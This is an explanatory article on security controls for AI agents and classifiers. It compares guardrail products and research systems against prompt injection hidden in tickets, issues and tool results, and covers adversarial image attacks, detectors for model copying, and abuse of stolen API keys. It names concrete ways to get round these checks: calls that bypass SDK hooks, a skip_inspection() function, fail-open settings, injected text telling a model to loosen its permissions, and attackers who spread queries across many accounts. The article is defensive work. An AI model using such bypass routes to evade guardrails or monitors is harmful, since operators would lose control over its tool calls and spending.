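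Cisco describes the SDK's checks on content but mentions no way to limit an argument such as the refund amount. The shop would therefore write the refund rule itself, preferably inside the refund tool, where it applies even to calls that bypass Cisco's hooks.

### AgentSpec: a trigger, a check and a response

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a general system for such rules, with a small language in which each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or have the model review its own plan. The researchers built AgentSpec into LangChain, a popular framework for writing agents.

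The researchers tested AgentSpec on an agent that writes and runs Python, using 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333. The paper reports that AgentSpec stopped more than 90% of unsafe runs. That figure appears to leave out two kinds of instruction for which the agent's code turned out not to contain the fault. Without those, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers then reviewed the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the result shows that the language can express useful rules but is weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

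Checking a rule's conditions took about 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the coding agent took 25 seconds on average to finish a task.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun also used OpenAI's o1 model to write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code in cases the model had not been shown. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the system files named in the examples. Others were too broad. For example, a rule meant to prevent a household robot from pouring liquids dangerously banned all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant. A person should therefore review any refund rule that a model writes.

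### Progent: permissions for one task at a time

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a separate set of permissions for each task. A tool call goes ahead only if a rule allows that tool with those arguments and no rule forbids it.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text that an attacker could control. For a request to resolve one ticket, the policy might allow the agent to read only that ticket. The agent may later need the refund tool, so the model can propose a new policy as the work proceeds. By then the model has read the ticket and may have been misled by it.

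Progent therefore compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that P allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An updated policy may remove permissions without approval, but adding any requires approval from a person or from a setting the operator has chosen. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the policies. In the main test, only 6% of updates needed approval.

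That test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides injections in the data agents read while doing banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. The agent and the policy writer both ran on GPT-4o.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every new permission approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every new permission | 0% |

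On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%, again with automatic approval. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions close to those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues also ran three prompt detectors on AgentDojo, including the Protect AI classifier that had uneven results in earlier tests, and found all three ineffective.

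Three adaptive attacks on Progent, including text that told the model to loosen the policy, raised the attack success rate only slightly. However, the researchers were testing their own system, and they left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Progent can't prevent such attacks, because the task permits the call. It also doesn't cover harmful text in the agent's answers.

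*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete policies, which are easy to get wrong, and that hostile tool results may cause an update to loosen them. The approval step helps against harmful updates only if the approver refuses them. In the refund case, a support manager might well approve access to the refund tool because handling complaints often requires it, so the limit on the refund amount would still matter.

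### Datadog's AI Guard

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has a competing product called AI Guard. Datadog's *Automatic Integrations* lists LangChain, OpenAI and Anthropic as the three Python libraries that AI Guard instruments without code changes. Datadog's *SDK* explains that for other code, developers call an evaluation function at the points they choose.

| | Cisco's `agentsec` | Datadog's AI Guard |
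|---|---|---|
| Languages | Python | Python, Node.js, Java, Ruby |
| Python libraries hooked automatically | OpenAI, Amazon Bedrock, Google, Cohere, Mistral, LiteLLM, MCP | LangChain, OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Effect of a block | An error that the application handles | An error that the application handles |
| Time limit for a check | None stated for the SDK | 10 seconds by default |

According to Datadog's *AI Guard*, the product evaluates the full conversation, including the developer's instructions. In one of Datadog's code examples, a user asks an agent to clean up temporary files, and the model proposes a command that shuts down the server. Administrators use that command every day, so a detector needs to see the user's request to tell that it is wrong here. In the refund case, a detector with the whole conversation might flag $480 as far more than the kettle cost, but this would again be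 an estimate.

AI Guard also has fixed controls. Datadog writes that customers can block a tool even if the service judges the call safe, or exempt a tool from blocking. These settings apply to the whole tool, so a shop could block all refunds but couldn't block only those over $100. In Progent's test, a filter that removed whole tools without considering their arguments stopped fewer attacks and prevented more legitimate work than Progent did.

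Cisco seems to be ahead of Datadog on MCP protection. According to the summary of Datadog's conference talk *From Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration*, the company is still exploring it. Datadog also claims in the summary that AI Guard blocks attacks without manual rule-writing. Cisco claims that indirect injections and data theft "are caught at the tool boundary". Neither company supports its claim with an independent test or an error rate.

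### Calls that bypass the hooks

A RASP agent protects only the functions it hooks. The documentation for version 2.1.3 of Cisco's SDK lists only one method for OpenAI's library, `chat.completions.create()`. OpenAI's newer Responses interface uses a different method, so a developer who uses it should confirm that Cisco's service receives the calls. The list doesn't include Anthropic's own library, although an agent could reach Anthropic's models through a supported library, such as Amazon's. An agent that contacts a model with plain HTTP requests would also bypass the wrappers.

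`protect()` has a similar gap for tools. It hooks the MCP library, but many agents have tools that are ordinary Python functions. If the shop's refund tool calls the payment company directly, there is no MCP call for `protect()` to inspect. Cisco's plug-in for Google's agent framework, ADK, covers a broader range of tools. Cisco describes four hooks that ADK itself runs, before and after each model call and each tool call.

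Cisco's accounts of the MCP hooks also differ. Both list tool calls, but the announcement adds prompt templates and data from outside servers, while the package documentation adds the method that fetches the descriptions of available tools. Each of these can carry hostile text into the prompt, so an operator should test each one by placing a harmless marker in it and checking whether the marker appears in Cisco's logs.

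Streamed answers are another weak point. Datadog's software can hold back a streamed response until it has been evaluated, but Datadog doesn't evaluate responses streamed through LangChain.

### Delay, and what happens in an outage

Each check in API mode is a separate request to an outside service. If an agent makes m model calls and k tool calls, and the SDK checks both sides of each, the number of checks is

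N = 2 × (m + k)

The refund takes three model calls (to open the ticket, propose the refund and write the reply) and two tool calls, so N is 10. If each check took a tenth of a second, the customer would wait one second longer. The tenth of a second is an assumption, because Cisco's announcement and package documentation give no latency figures.

Checks can sometimes run alongside the work they inspect. Datadog's *Manual Integrations* describes a proxy that evaluates the prompt while the model processes it and rejects the request if the prompt fails. This is reasonable for a model call because the answer has no effect until the proxy releases it. A refund takes effect when it is issued, so its check has to finish first.

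If the inspection service is unreachable, the application can fail open and continue without a check, or fail closed and stop. The package documentation doesn't state which the SDK does by default. The ADK plug-in has a `fail_open` setting, and Cisco's examples enable both it and enforce mode. An agent built from these examples would block attacks only while the service is available. NVIDIA's *Cisco AI Defense Integration*, which connects the same service to NVIDIA's own guardrail software, fails closed in its sample settings, with a limit of 30 seconds per check.

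Datadog's product can also fail open because of a set-up error. In Node.js, Java and Ruby, the evaluation function returns ALLOW for every request if the operator forgets to set one environment variable. In Java, it also does this if Datadog's agent isn't running. The application still appears to work normally, but operators can catch the mistake by sending a known attack after every deployment and checking that the verdict is DENY.

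The choice can differ by tool. A service with 0.1% downtime is unavailable for about 43 minutes a month. During those minutes, the shop's agent could keep answering questions about delivery times while refunds wait for a person. A fixed rule inside the refund tool keeps working because it doesn't depend on the service.

Both products can run without blocking. AI Guard and Cisco's ADK plug-in monitor by default, so they record attacks but don't block them unless the operator changes the setting.

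### Agents that another company runs

An in-process hook requires control of the process. Datadog demonstrated the difference this control makes by running the same injection, hidden in a GitHub issue, against an agent it built and ran itself and against a managed Amazon Bedrock agent. Amazon runs the managed agent's cycle of model calls, and the developer's code runs only when the agent uses a tool.

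In the managed agent, the developer could scan the issue's text after the agent had fetched it. But Datadog reports that the developer could not evaluate the model's next decision, which was to fetch a secret, before that call ran. A guardrail could still withhold the secret from the model after the call, but checking a refund at that stage would be too late. The shop's fixed rule would still work in a managed agent, because the refund function is the developer's own code and needs only the shop's records.

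Amazon and other cloud companies also offer services that run an agent written by the customer. Cisco's SDK can work there because it is deployed with the customer's code.

### Hostile code and shared prompts

The SDK has no defence against malicious code inside the agent's own process. Python's audit hooks had the same problem with hostile packages. Such code could bypass the SDK's checks by restoring the original library methods, or simply use `skip_inspection()`, an SDK function that turns off checks for selected calls. Developers need this function for tasks such as health checks, but any package in the process can import it. Payment limits are therefore safest in a separate service with its own credentials, where code in the agent's process can't change them.

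Inspection can also send personal data outside the company. Support tickets contain names, addresses and complaints, and Cisco's *AI Defense Inspection API* explains that in API mode the application sends prompts and responses to Cisco's endpoint. NVIDIA's page mentions private deployments of the service, which may suit companies that can't send this text outside. Datadog's AI Guard receives whole conversations and, according to Datadog, runs on both commercial OpenAI models and models that Datadog hosts. A customer should ask whether its conversations also reach OpenAI, and whether its own privacy terms allow that.

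## Attacks spread over many requests: altered images, model copying and cost abuse

Cisco's SDK, like most of the defences described so far, checks one request, prompt or tool call at a time. Some attacks consist entirely of requests that pass such checks. An attacker may search for an image that fools a classifier, copy a language model or run up a large bill with a stolen key. A defender usually has to compare many requests to detect these attacks.

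### A valid file and a wrong label

Suppose an online marketplace uses an image classifier to reject photos of banned weapons. A seller alters a photo of a flick knife so slightly that no buyer would notice, and the classifier labels it a pen.

Neither a WAF nor a RASP agent has anything to match, because the photo is a valid file, the program runs as its developers intended, and only the label is wrong. A WAF rule can't list the altered pixels as a known pattern, because which alteration works depends on the photo and the classifier. A RASP agent that could reliably tell when the label was wrong would be a better classifier, so the marketplace would replace the existing classifier with it.

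Researchers usually limit how far the attacker may change each number in the image. A colour image stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. A common limit is 8/255, which Chen (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, applied to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos. If the values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the limit on the change δ is

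|δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 ≈ 0.031 for every value i

A value of 120 can therefore become anything from 112 to 128. That is hard to notice, but a CIFAR-10 photo has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and the attacker can change all of them. Suppose, for simplicity, that the classifier multiplies each value by a weight w and adds up the results to get a score for "weapon". If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by

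ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If the average weight is 0.01, changing one value lowers the score by about 0.0003, while changing all 3,072 lowers it by 0.96, which could easily reverse a close decision. Small changes can add up in much the same way in real classifiers, though these are more complicated than a weighted sum.

### Why the attacker has to ask so often

An attacker who has the classifier's weights can work out the changes to an image on a private computer. The marketplace then receives only the finished image, so comparing requests doesn't help detect the attack. Without the weights, the attacker has to submit an altered image, adjust it based on the answer and try again. Services that return a confidence score for each label give the attacker more information per query than those that return only a label.

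In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) ran eight attacks of this kind on four classifiers. The average number of queries per attack ranged from about 1,000 to 96,000. Nearly all of each attack's queries were tiny variations of one picture, a pattern that honest users rarely produce.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed looking for these variations with a stateful detector, which keeps a record of past queries. This early version compared each image with earlier ones from the same account and flagged the account if they were too similar. However, Li, Shan and colleagues found that an attacker got about 50 answers before the detector flagged an account. In one run, an attacker who opened a new account after each ban sent 328 queries, got answers to 322 of them and completed the attack.

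Treating all users as a single account would close that gap, but it made the detector far too slow. Checking a new image against a million stored ones took 12 seconds.

### Blacklight, step by step

Blacklight compares each image with those from every account, and it does so quickly because it compares short fingerprints instead of whole images. For a small photo, it works as follows:

1. It adds a secret random offset s to each pixel value x and reduces the result to a few coarse levels: Q(x) = ⌊((x + s) mod 255) / 50⌋. With an offset of 10, the values 120 and 124 both become level 2.
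2. It lays out the levels in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values. A row of 3,072 values gives 3,053 overlapping segments.
3. It hashes each segment, which means that it converts the segment to a number from which nobody can practically recover the original. Any change of level in a segment gives a completely different hash.
4. It sorts the hashes by size and keeps the top 50 as the image's fingerprint.
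5. It looks up these 50 hashes among the stored fingerprints. If any earlier image shares more than 25 of them, Blacklight rejects the query.

The coarse levels are only for detection, and the classifier still receives the original image.

A short calculation shows why tiny edits leave most of the fingerprint intact. If every value differs by d from the earlier image, a segment of w values keeps its hash with a probability of about

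P = (1 − d / q)ʷ

where q is the width of a level, 50 here, and w is 20. With a difference of 1, P is 0.67, so the two fingerprints share about 33 of their 50 hashes and Blacklight rejects the second image. With a difference of 10, P is about 1%, and they probably share one hash or none. Two separate photos of the same knife would normally differ by more than that.

The researchers ran each attack 1,000 times on three of the classifiers and 500 times on the fourth, with up to 100,000 queries per attempt. The ranges below cover the eight attacks:

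| Images | Attack queries flagged | Average queries before first detection | Attacks that succeeded without Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 64–99.9% | 2–18 | 1–92% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 64–100% | 2–22 | 17–100% |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 64–99% | 2–25 | 89–100% |
| Larger photos (ImageNet) | 95–99.6% | 2–42 | 20–100% |

When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded. The lowest detection figures all come from one older attack that progresses slowly. On small photos, the check took 4 to 8 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 50 milliseconds for the classifier. On film reviews, the method also stopped three attacks on a text classifier and flagged 0.49% of harmless reviews.

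Blacklight's false-positive rate was below 0.1% in the main test. It rose to 0.37% on photos that all came from the same Flickr search term, and to 1.74% on frames from videos of celebrities. The researchers had already removed exact duplicates from both collections. These duplicates made up about 1.3% of the Flickr photos.

That matters for the marketplace, where a seller who relists an item often uploads the same photo again. The application can store its previous answer and return it for an identical file. The attacker learns nothing from the repeated answer, and the honest seller gets no error message.

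### What later attacks and defences changed

These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) found that adaptive attackers could defeat Blacklight and similar detectors by learning from refusals. Prompt detectors have the same weakness.

Operators can make Blacklight stricter, but it will then flag more legitimate images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a detector of this type can catch at a given false-positive rate. In Blacklight's own tests against one attack that made larger changes to CIFAR-10 photos, lowering the threshold from 25 shared hashes to 15 raised detection from 55% to 80%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from zero to 0.74%. For a marketplace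 that receives a million photos a day, that rate would mean 7,400 wrongly rejected uploads.

A detector can also judge the whole series of queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new image to the most similar earlier ones, gradually building a graph. Harmless images form scattered, irregular groups, while an attack produces a cluster of variations around one image, then another cluster a little further on, so its graph grows like a tree. An adaptive attacker can keep each pair of images just different enough to pass Blacklight's threshold, but the queries still form a tree. In the paper's tests, adaptive attacks succeeded 77.6% of the time against Blacklight and 4.1% of the time against the new detector, which flagged 0.04% of harmless images.

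*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) deals with false alarms. A fixed security camera sends a series of nearly identical pictures, which Blacklight can't distinguish from an attack. In the CIFAR-10 part of the test, Blacklight flagged 31% of the harmless images. About 29% of those images were camera stills, so it probably flagged almost all of the stills. The celebrity videos caused far fewer false alarms, presumably because people and cameras move. Retuning Blacklight removed the false alarms but reduced the share of attack queries it caught from 97% to 67%.

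Lee, Fang and Chang's detector adds a second check for groups of similar images. It looks at how the classifier's confidence in its first label changes from one image to the next. For camera stills, the confidence should go up and down at random. In an attack, each image builds on the previous answers, so the confidence tends to drift. A standard statistical test, the Ljung–Box test, measures this. In its simplest form, which looks back only one step, it calculates

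Q = n × (n + 2) × r² / (n − 1)

where n is the number of images and r is the correlation between each confidence value and the one before it. With 15 images, the fewest the detector accepts, a correlation of 0.6 gives a Q of 6.6, which would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.2 gives 0.7, which would occur by chance 39% of the time. The detector raises an alarm if the probability is below 2.5%.

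This version caught practically all attack queries, with an average false-positive rate of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. On average, it needed up to 20 queries to detect an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, still far fewer than most attacks take. Lee and colleagues also tested 100 series of consecutive camera stills and had no false alarms, but a car slowly approaching a camera could make the confidence rise steadily without an attacker. A 6% false-positive rate would be too high for the marketplace, though its photos should be much less alike than those in the test.

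Attacks have improved too. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports an attack that Blacklight never flagged. The developers of these attacks and defences each ran their own tests, so it's hard to say which side is ahead.

An operator can at least avoid refusing flagged photos immediately, since the attacker learns from each immediate refusal exactly which images are too similar. The marketplace could instead hold a flagged photo for human review and reply hours later, as it may already do with doubtful listings. The detector belongs in the application, after the step that decodes and resizes the upload, because a WAF may receive only the first part of the file.

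### Memory, privacy and many accounts

Blacklight stores about 2 GB of fingerprints per million images. Li, Shan and colleagues cite a figure of 300 million images a day for Facebook's content moderation, which would require about 600 GB a day. Operators therefore have to delete old fingerprints regularly, and a patient attacker can wait for each deletion before continuing. The researchers calculated that even with daily deletion, the fastest attack would take 1,092 days, because Blacklight caught the attacker so quickly after each deletion. If a slower detector let 50 queries through each day before catching the attacker, a 1,200-query attack would take 24 days.

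Storing hashes protects privacy better than storing photos, since nobody can rebuild a photo from its hash. The operator can still tell when two customers send the same photo, and has to make that comparison to catch an attacker who uses several accounts. Records of text may reveal more, because an operator that wants to find prompts with similar meanings has to store embeddings, which represent what users wrote about.

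Some defences work without a history of requests. Chen's method slightly adjusts the confidence scores the classifier returns, so that an attacker who follows them alters the image in the wrong direction. Under an attack with 2,500 queries, a classifier protected this way was still 80.6% accurate, compared with 67.4% for the best earlier defence, which trains the classifier on altered images. Chen's method is designed for attacks that use scores, so a service that returns only labels needs a different defence.

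*FlowGuard* (2026) describes a detector that judges each query by how probable it would be among normal data. It protects classifiers that look for intrusions in energy systems against attackers who have no real data and so try to copy the classifier with artificial queries. The evaluation includes an attacker who spreads the queries over 100 identities. A detector that examines each identity separately then has only a hundredth of the evidence for each one, whereas FlowGuard doesn't use identities. However, an attacker with realistic data would send queries that look normal.

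The problem is harder for a chat service, because people ask language models almost anything. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) considers an attacker who divides the queries among K accounts, each of which sends about as many as a typical user, so that no single account is unusual. The provider has to find a pattern across accounts, with a false alarm in at most 1% of the weeks without an attack.

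The paper uses real conversations from a public collection, with 50 attacking accounts that make up 14% to 50% of all accounts in a given week. On a service with 100,000 accounts, they would make up 0.05%. If a test flagged all 50 of them and 1% of the innocent accounts, fewer than 5% of the roughly 1,050 flagged accounts would be attackers. Detection in the paper's smaller groups would therefore not guarantee detection on a large service.

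### Copying a language model

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but a competitor can also do it without permission. Blacklight's method would be little use here because it detects the nearly identical queries needed to attack an image classifier, and someone copying a language model wants varied questions.

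Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of copying its Claude models in this way. It reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges reported | What the prompts targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
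| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, control of a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could probably reach in a few weeks. Anthropic writes that the companies bought access from resellers who run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

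Limits on each account therefore make copying more expensive without preventing it. To collect N answers in D days with a limit of R answers per account per day, a copier needs

K = N / (R × D)

accounts. For 13 million answers in 30 days, a limit of 1,000 a day requires about 430 accounts, and a limit of 100 a day requires about 4,300. The resellers' network was larger than either, and 100 answers a day would be too few for many companies that build software on a model.

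The signals that Anthropic describes come from several parts of its business, and a WAF would have only some of them:

| Signal | Where a provider would find it |
|---|---|
| Linked network addresses and synchronised timing | Edge proxy or WAF |
| The same payment method on several accounts | Billing system |
| Variations of one prompt across many accounts | Application or prompt logs |
| The same behaviour on another company's service | Reports from that company |

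Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt is harmless on its own, and a prompt detector should let it through. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Repetition alone would not be suspicious, since an honest company that processes invoices may send the same instructions just as often, though normally from one account in its own name.

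Request metadata also helped Anthropic attribute the campaigns. Anthropic matched some of the metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's queries with that company's product plans. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic noticed the campaign. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to it.

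All these figures are Anthropic's own, and Lichtenberg (2026), reporting for Fortune, treats them as allegations. The total depends on how Anthropic separated copying from the resellers' other traffic, which it doesn't explain, and it gives no false-positive rate for its detectors. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it uses the case to argue for restricting chip exports to China. Other companies made similar claims in the same month. According to the law and policy site Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. That makes the general pattern more believable, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's numbers.

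In response, Anthropic tightened its checks on new accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the account types the resellers had exploited most. It has also begun sharing technical details with other AI companies and cloud providers. It is working on ways to make its models' answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers, but has published no results.

### Stolen keys and exposed servers

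A program that uses a commercial model sends an API key with each request, which the provider uses for billing. The Langflow attackers searched for such keys. Security companies call the theft of model access LLMjacking. A thief's request often contains nothing that a WAF rule or prompt detector would block, because its format is valid, its key is genuine and its prompt is harmless.

Some thieves don't need a key, because some companies leave model servers open to the internet without a login. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports 35,000 attack sessions on decoy servers between December 2025 and January 2026. Techzine reports an average of 972 a day, which implies about 36 days of recording. Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. As with Sysdig's decoys, the count covers attempts, not losses.

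The campaign was organised as a business. According to SecurityWeek, one group scanned the internet for open servers, and within two to eight hours a second group checked which models each server offered and how good the answers were. A marketplace then sold access to more than 30 models. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports prices 40% to 60% below the official ones. The reseller kept this money while the victim paid for the computation.

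An open server needs a login, which a reverse proxy can enforce if the model server can't. The most reliable way to block a stolen key is often to check where the request comes from. A company's servers usually have fixed addresses, so a rule can accept the key only from those addresses. This fails if the thief is running code on one of those servers, as the Langflow attackers were, and it doesn't suit keys in programs that run on employees' laptops.

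### Counting tokens instead of requests

Rate limits are the usual protection against excessive use, but most were designed for websites, where one request costs about as much as another. With a language model, the cost depends mainly on the number of tokens. If an account may send r requests a minute and each contains L tokens, it can use

T = r × L

tokens a minute. The table assumes a limit of 60 requests a minute and an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens:

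| Tokens per request | Tokens per minute | Cost per minute | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30,000 | $0.09 | $130 |
| 200,000 | 12 million | $36 | $51,840 |

Both accounts stay within the same limit, but one costs 400 times as much as the other. An operator would have to lower the limit to less than one request a minute to make the large requests affordable, which would make ordinary chat impossible.

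A limit on tokens solves this, but it's harder to enforce because nobody knows the length of an answer in advance. A WAF can limit prompt tokens by estimating the prompt's length, as Cloudflare does with its token-count field, but the application has to limit answer tokens. Before each model call, the application can subtract the prompt's tokens and the longest permitted answer from the account's budget, then return any unused tokens after the call. With a 500-token prompt and a maximum answer of 1,000 tokens, it sets aside 1,500. If the answer takes 300, it returns 700. If the application didn't set tokens aside first, many simultaneous requests could pass the check before it had counted any of their tokens.

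The application should also count model calls rather than user messages. In the earlier company assistant example, one question led to three calls, and each call included the text of the previous ones. An attacker who gets an agent to keep repeating a task could use a great many tokens with a single request.

A daily token cap limits the damage from a stolen key even if nobody notices the theft. Suppose an application normally uses 2 million tokens a day and its operator sets a cap of 6 million. A thief who uses 12 million tokens a minute reaches the cap in 30 seconds, at a cost of $18. But the cap also stops the operator's application for the rest of the day. Operators should give each application a separate key with its own cap, so that the theft of a key from a test script doesn't take the customer chat offline.
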